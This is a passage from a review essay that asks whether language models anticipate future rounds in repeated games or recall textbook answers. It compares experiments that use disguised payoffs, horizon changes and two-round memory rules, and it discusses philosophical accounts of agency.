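4. So a change in a model's moves when the horizon changes does not show strategy.

Models' training text certainly includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the usual advice appears in their explanations. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo for an opening move, and both cited tit for tat. The case for imitation is weaker for a game with random payoffs and meaningless labels, since nobody has written about that particular game.

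Training text is also less consistent than the imitation argument implies. Textbooks derive defection in all ten rounds of a ten-round game, reports of experiments describe people who cooperate until near the end, and popular accounts recommend tit for tat. The same literature contains the formula for the threshold and worked examples. A model that imitates all this could play in almost any way, so the imitation argument gives no definite prediction until someone specifies which passages the model imitates.

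A model could reproduce an association without weighing consequences, but that doesn't mean it does. When text describes thousands of games with different payoffs, a network may predict it better by learning to calculate the answers than by storing them. It may memorise answers first. Payne and Alloui-Cros mention earlier work on "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only later learns a rule that covers new ones.

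The conclusion holds for horizon sensitivity alone, but not for a change that appears at the right threshold in an unfamiliar game. Learning from text also doesn't rule out strategy. An economics student who reads about backward induction and then realises that a builder may cut corners on the last job is thinking strategically. The dispute is over whether a model can apply what it has read to a new case in the same way.

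### "Retrieval, not computation"

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) provides the best evidence for the imitation argument. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The title refers to a theory of how deeply players think about one another. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. Teo hypothesises that a model learns in training which level goes with which type of game and keeps to that level throughout. Teo calls this "retrieval, not computation", meaning that the model recognises the category, such as an open-ended public goods game, and recalls a suitable way to play without working anything out from the current round.

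In Teo's public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute everything earns 44, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If the other players would stop contributing for good after a defection, a player who always contributes everything can expect to earn at least as much as one who defects when the continuation probability is at least (44−32)/(44−20) = 0.5.

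The opening prompt specified either ten rounds or an open-ended series with an 80% chance of a further round each time. The post-trained 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended version, depending on the temperature. The smaller models and all the base versions gave about the same number in both.

An 80% chance of continuing means five rounds on average, so the 32B model gave more in the game that would probably be shorter. A model that associated more rounds with more cooperation would have done the opposite. Game theory predicts the difference, because full contribution can be an equilibrium when the chance of continuing is 80%, while backward induction leads to no contributions in a fixed ten-round game. But textbooks commonly contrast finite and open-ended games, and an experiment that tests only one probability can't show whether the model calculated its contribution or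 recalled that contrast.

Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." to a prompt. A player who cared only about their own tokens would give nothing, and people usually give somewhat less than they otherwise would. The 32B model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise.

The final-round prompt has a flaw, though. It describes a ten-round task, lists only two past rounds, and then announces the final one, so a model could reasonably discount the announcement. This matters because Teo attributes the 32B model's horizon effect to retrieval mainly on the basis of the final-round result. Yet Teo's description of the method says that a reasoning agent would track the horizon and a retrieving agent would not, and by that standard the 32B model passed as a reasoning agent.

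The result also counts against the imitation argument. If training text associates final rounds with defection, a model that reproduces such associations should have defected when told in the prompt that a round was the last. Teo's evidence supports a narrower claim, that the 32B model learned a way of playing each type of game and does not adjust it to the stage of the game.

The base versions raise another difficulty for the imitation explanation. They had learned from the same text without later assistant training, so an association that came straight from that text should have been clearest in them, but it wasn't. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the horizon effect in their shared-resource game was stronger after post-training. The sceptic can answer that post-training makes a remembered association easier to trigger, since a base model that continues a document needn't act on everything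 it has learned.

Two of Teo's other findings seem to support retrieval, but neither is conclusive. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, whereas people's contributions in an earlier experiment fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo infers from this that the models don't revise their expectations during a game. But each model played with copies of itself, and when Teo stated what the others would give, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, much as people do, so it had no reason to give less if its partners kept contributing.

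In the other game, 18 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The 32B model answered 44.44, which is 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice, with almost no variation at any temperature. It could have recalled a stored answer, but calculating the number each time would also give the same result.

Teo notes that the evidence comes from a single model family and shows how the models behave, not what they compute internally. Larger models do defect in an announced last round, as Affonso found with Gemini 3 Pro, and Teo suggests that this ability may appear only above 32 billion parameters.

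### New opponents and random endings

Payne and Alloui-Cros reply to sceptics that memorisation was of little use in their tournaments, because nobody could have looked up the winning strategy in advance. The models faced other language models, whose play the literature had not yet described, and a player that moved at random. Each match could also end after any round.

However, the literature discusses random endings and unfamiliar opponents at length. Payne and Alloui-Cros's introduction cites earlier work on noisy play and varied horizons, including Dal Bó's. Axelrod's tournaments pitted strategies against opponents their designers hadn't seen, and tit for tat became famous for doing well in them. A model could therefore recall advice that suits this tournament without recalling the tournament itself.

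Gemini 2.5 Flash gave such advice when it recommended tit for tat as "highly effective" in repeated dilemmas, in the explanation where it had mistaken a 75% chance of ending for an expected length of four rounds. The model seems to have retrieved a strategy suited to a match of that length. It did more than retrieve, because it used a number from the prompt in its estimate, but it did not compare what each move would earn.

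Payne and Alloui-Cros's better evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played very differently at the same odds. Both were presumably trained on much the same literature, so the literature alone can't determine how a model plays. Differences in post-training could still lead two models to draw on different parts of it.

Adapting to an opponent doesn't settle the question either. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) pitted models against 240 classic strategies and found that they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy, but tit for tat, which simply copies the opponent's last move, adjusts within one. Repeated rock-paper-scissors is harder to win by recalling training text, because a player has to spot the pattern in a particular opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026)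 found that frontier LLMs model their opponents in more sophisticated ways than people do in this game. This is good evidence of computation rather than recall, but predicting an opponent's next throw doesn't require considering later rounds.

### A test with two rounds of memory

Pal and colleagues looked for a part of the prisoner's dilemma that the literature has hardly covered. Most research on strategies considers rules based only on the previous round. Such a rule needs five decisions, while a rule based on the previous two rounds needs 21. If each decision is either to cooperate or to defect, the number of possible rules rises from 32 to about two million, so models can't have read about most of them.

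Pal and colleagues asked five models for each of the 21 decisions fifty times. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced rules that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and against which no opponent can do better by playing a different rule, at least in a practically endless game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B did not.

A model could have passed this test by ignoring the older round. In the main experiment, where models saw only one past round, all five produced rules that met the same standard in endless games. GPT-4o may have mostly reused its rule from that experiment. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation and always defected after its partner had exploited it, whatever had happened in the older round.

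Claude and GPT-5 did use the extra information. Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it one round earlier. GPT-5 was willing to cooperate after being exploited if it had exploited its partner one round earlier, as if the two were now even. These choices are harder to explain as stored answers, although the idea of being even is also common outside game theory. The test did not vary the expected future, so it measures whether models can extend what they know, not whether they anticipate future interactions. Asking the same 21 questions with different chances of the game ending would test both.

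When Pal and colleagues added the unusual instruction "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to almost constant defection. But any partner that retaliates will soon stop cooperating, which leaves nothing to exploit. The models seem to have responded more to the word "exploit" than to what exploiting a partner over several rounds would require.

### Familiar games in disguise

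If a model relies on recognising a famous game, its answer should stay the same when the payoffs change but the name does not. Ong swapped the payoffs of the two moves, so that "defect" became the move that benefits both players. A model that reads the payoffs and opens with the mutually beneficial move should then choose "defect". The table shows the percentage of 20 runs in which the models chose "defect" in the first round.

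| Model | Prompt names the prisoner's dilemma | Name removed, "cooperate" and "defect" kept | Neutral story, moves called X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, move only | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral Nemo, reasoning first | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Mistral Nemo, move only | 0 | 0 | 90 |

With the usual payoffs, the corresponding rates were between 0 and 25%. Both models could therefore use the payoffs, but they did not do so when the game had a famous name. Reasoning made GPT-4o worse when only the name was missing, because it recognised the game anyway and then recalled some of the payoffs in the prompt incorrectly. The prompts never gave the number of rounds, so the neutral version shows that the models found the mutually beneficial move, but not that they chose it for the sake of later rounds.

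*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* goes further by using 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, six of which were social dilemmas. Three Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models that always cooperated in the named prisoner's dilemma cooperated in at most 39% of rounds in any of these six. However, the models didn't show much skill without the familiar words. Across all 48 games, play ended up close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for the best model and in none for Llama 3 70B. These were equilibria of a single round, so the measure may miss some sensible play over 50 rounds. But in five games, with sampling made as predictable as possible, two copies of Llama 3 8B repeated the same pair of moves from round two onwards, even though one copy lost every time.

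A similar gap appears in single-round games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B solved every textbook game but only 34% of unnamed games with two moves per player and 2% of those with five. Giving the model three worked examples lowered the 34% to 10%, perhaps because it tried to match new games to the examples.

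Nie and colleagues then trained the model on solved games with two or three moves per player. Given four attempts at each game, it solved 61% of unseen games with five moves per player. Its answers also stayed nearly consistent when the researchers reordered the moves or rescaled the payoffs, which suggests it had learned an approximate method. The same network could thus recall answers before this training and compute them afterwards, and in a textbook game nobody could tell which it was doing from the answer alone.

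Changing a game's labels and changing its payoffs can have separate effects. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) gave a repeated prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt in one variant and only the stag hunt's labels in another. They conclude that the models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, had limited sensitivity to incentives.

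None of these experiments varied the horizon. Pal and colleagues varied it and labelled the moves L and R, and GPT-5 still defected in the announced last round. Horizon effects can therefore persist without the words "cooperate" and "defect". But the prompts kept Axelrod's payoffs, which a model might recognise from its training text even without those words. A harder test would combine neutral labels, unfamiliar payoffs and several horizons.

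### Three explanations compared

A third possibility, between recalling an answer and calculating one, is that the model has learned a general rule, such as "cooperate with cooperators while plenty of rounds remain", and applies it to games it has never seen. The table compares what each explanation predicts for a player trying to maximise its own points.

| | Retrieved answer | Learned rule of thumb | Computed continuation value |
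|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Play differs between types of game, such as one-shot and open-ended, but hardly with the exact probability | Play changes with the probability, perhaps at a round number such as 50%, whatever the payoffs | Play changes near the threshold for the partner's strategy, and the switching point moves with the payoffs |
| **Last rounds** | Defects if the wording resembles familiar examples | Defects in any announced last round, but may miss good reasons to defect earlier | Defects in the last round, and earlier if the partner will defect at the end anyway |
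| **Disguised games** | The horizon effect disappears | The effect survives new names if the model can still tell which move is cooperative | The effect survives any clear description |
| **Unfamiliar payoffs** | Same answer as in the famous version | Right in typical games, wrong in unusual ones | Right in both, apart from errors in arithmetic |

Claude Sonnet 4 fits the first column quite well. When Pal and colleagues added no instruction about how to play, the model followed the same cooperative rule whether the chance of the game ending was 1% or 50%, but it never cooperated in the single-round control. It also cooperated in the announced last round of a ten-round game, which neither of the other explanations would predict. The small models Liu and colleagues tested fit the column too, since the prospect of more rounds clearly raised their cooperation in only one of three games with similar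 incentives.

Stored answers poorly explain how GPT-5.1 played a *centipede game*. In this game, two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either pass or take 75% of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player with 25%. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compared two versions that differed only in what happened if nobody ever took. In one, both players got nothing, and in the other, they split the pot equally. Most models played the two versions alike. GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-split version, but in the version where both could end up with nothing, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

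A payoff at the end of the game changed GPT-5.1's earlier moves, which is anticipation that a single answer memorized for "centipede game" wouldn't produce. But backward induction in a standard centipede game leads the first player to take on the first move, so a rule such as "get out before a bad ending" explains GPT-5.1's play at least as well as a full calculation does.

Some evidence counts against calculation in particular models. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, because the formula divides one difference in payoffs by another. But Huynh and colleagues found that Mistral Large defected more when the payoffs were larger. This isn't necessarily an arithmetic mistake, since people may also care more about points when the stakes are high, but it doesn't fit a player that only compares totals.

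Models may also infer part of what they need and then not use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games, including repeated games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Probes of the models' activations usually gave more accurate estimates of a game's hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, than the models' stated beliefs did. Making the best move given the probes' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. The models were inferring something about opponents they had never met, so they weren't just repeating training text, but their expectations only weakly influenced their moves.

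To tell whether a model is calculating or following a rule of thumb, an experimenter needs a game where the usual rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose a worker earns 4 points for a round of hard work and 3 for an easy one, but after a single round of hard work the boss raises the quota, and the worker earns only 1 point in every later round. In an announced last round, working hard is better. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, always taking it easy is worth 3/(1−δ) and working hard now is worth 4 + δ/(1−δ), so taking it easy is better when δ is above 1/3. A model that had only learned to cooperate more when the future is long would instead be more likely to work hard as δ rises. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and a model may have read about it, so the experimenter should describe the game without bosses or quotas.

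Current frontier models can solve far harder problems than this one when asked, but existing experiments don't show whether the models make such comparisons unprompted when they choose a move. The transfer after fine-tuning in *The Memory Curse* suggests that even a small model can learn something more general than stored answers. To find out whether it learned a rule or a calculation, researchers would have to vary the horizon and the payoffs together.

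### What "genuine" strategy would require

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes predicting a system's behaviour by asking what it wants, what it believes, and what would be rational for it to do. People do this when they play against a chess computer, because they can expect a good move without knowing how the program works. Dennett holds that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour in a wide range of situations, the system really has beliefs and desires.

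By this standard, a model is a strategist to the extent that treating it as one predicts its moves better than a simpler description does. GPT-5's moves in the ten-round games fit both a player that wants points and knows when the game ends, and the simpler rule "cooperate, then defect in round ten". Only more varied games would show which description predicts better. Treating Liu and colleagues' small models as far-sighted players predicts their moves poorly, because it wrongly implies that the horizon would matter about equally in all three games.

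Ned Block argued in 1981 that behaving intelligently is not enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person might say in a conversation of limited length. Block thought this machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because it would only be looking up its replies.

Such a table is easy to build for a single ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A player can face 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories, and a phone could store a move for each. If each of the four payoffs can be any whole number from 0 to 100, the table needs about 36 trillion entries, and more if the number of rounds also varies. A model with 32 billion parameters could not store that many, so playing well in all these games would require some general method. Block's point holds in principle, but for real models it is a practical reason to test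 many unfamiliar games.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot plays a character, and that words such as "wants" and "believes" apply to the character more than to the model. If so, a model's concern for later rounds might be part of playing a game theorist, and disappear in another role. Pal and colleagues' one-line instructions show how easily a role can change. "Be a saint" led four of the five models to cooperate unconditionally. "Play like a pro" moved Claude from Forgiver to win-stay lose-shift and Llama from a generous tit for tat to grim trigger.

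Role play can involve calculation, though. An actor playing a chess champion can repeat moves from a script, but if the scene includes a real game against a stranger, the actor has to find good moves. Shanahan's account explains why a model's aims might vary from prompt to prompt, but not how the model chooses actions that suit those aims.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

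Ong's swapped payoffs are much like the altered heater. GPT-4o adapted to them when the prompt used neutral wording, but not when it named the prisoner's dilemma. A test of anticipation should change how a present move affects later rounds. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed such a test in the donation game described earlier, where its giving depended entirely on whether others would hear about it.

The thermostat example also applies to training. A model may fail to adapt when a prompt describes new consequences, even though training with those consequences would have produced a different model. Then the model and its training together meet Kenton and colleagues' criterion, but the model choosing a move does not. For example, Krueger and colleagues' simple learners began to cooperate when an outer training loop selected for cooperation.

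Passing the test through prompts alone doesn't fully answer Block's objection, since a large enough lookup table could contain an entry for every description of the consequences. Researchers can make a lookup table a less likely explanation by using descriptions that no training text contains, or by changing the model's expectations directly. Sobotka and colleagues tried changing them directly by steering a model's activations towards a particular belief, but this had only a weak effect on its moves.

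Imitating a strategist well enough could amount to strategy. Repeating what strategists have written does not, but in a game that nobody has described, a model has nothing to repeat. To make the move a strategist would make, it has to respond, at least approximately, to the payoffs, the partner and the chance of further rounds. If it did this reliably across many such games, it would be acting strategically, even though it had learned the skill by imitation.

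Strategy and imitation could still differ in what the model is trying to achieve. A strategist normally keeps the same goal when someone rewords the problem, while an imitator's goal may change with the character it is playing. Claude Sonnet 4's abrupt change after one added line about points would fit imitation. But people also play differently when told to win, so stable goals are a matter of degree. A model could plan well for later rounds in one conversation and ignore them in the next.
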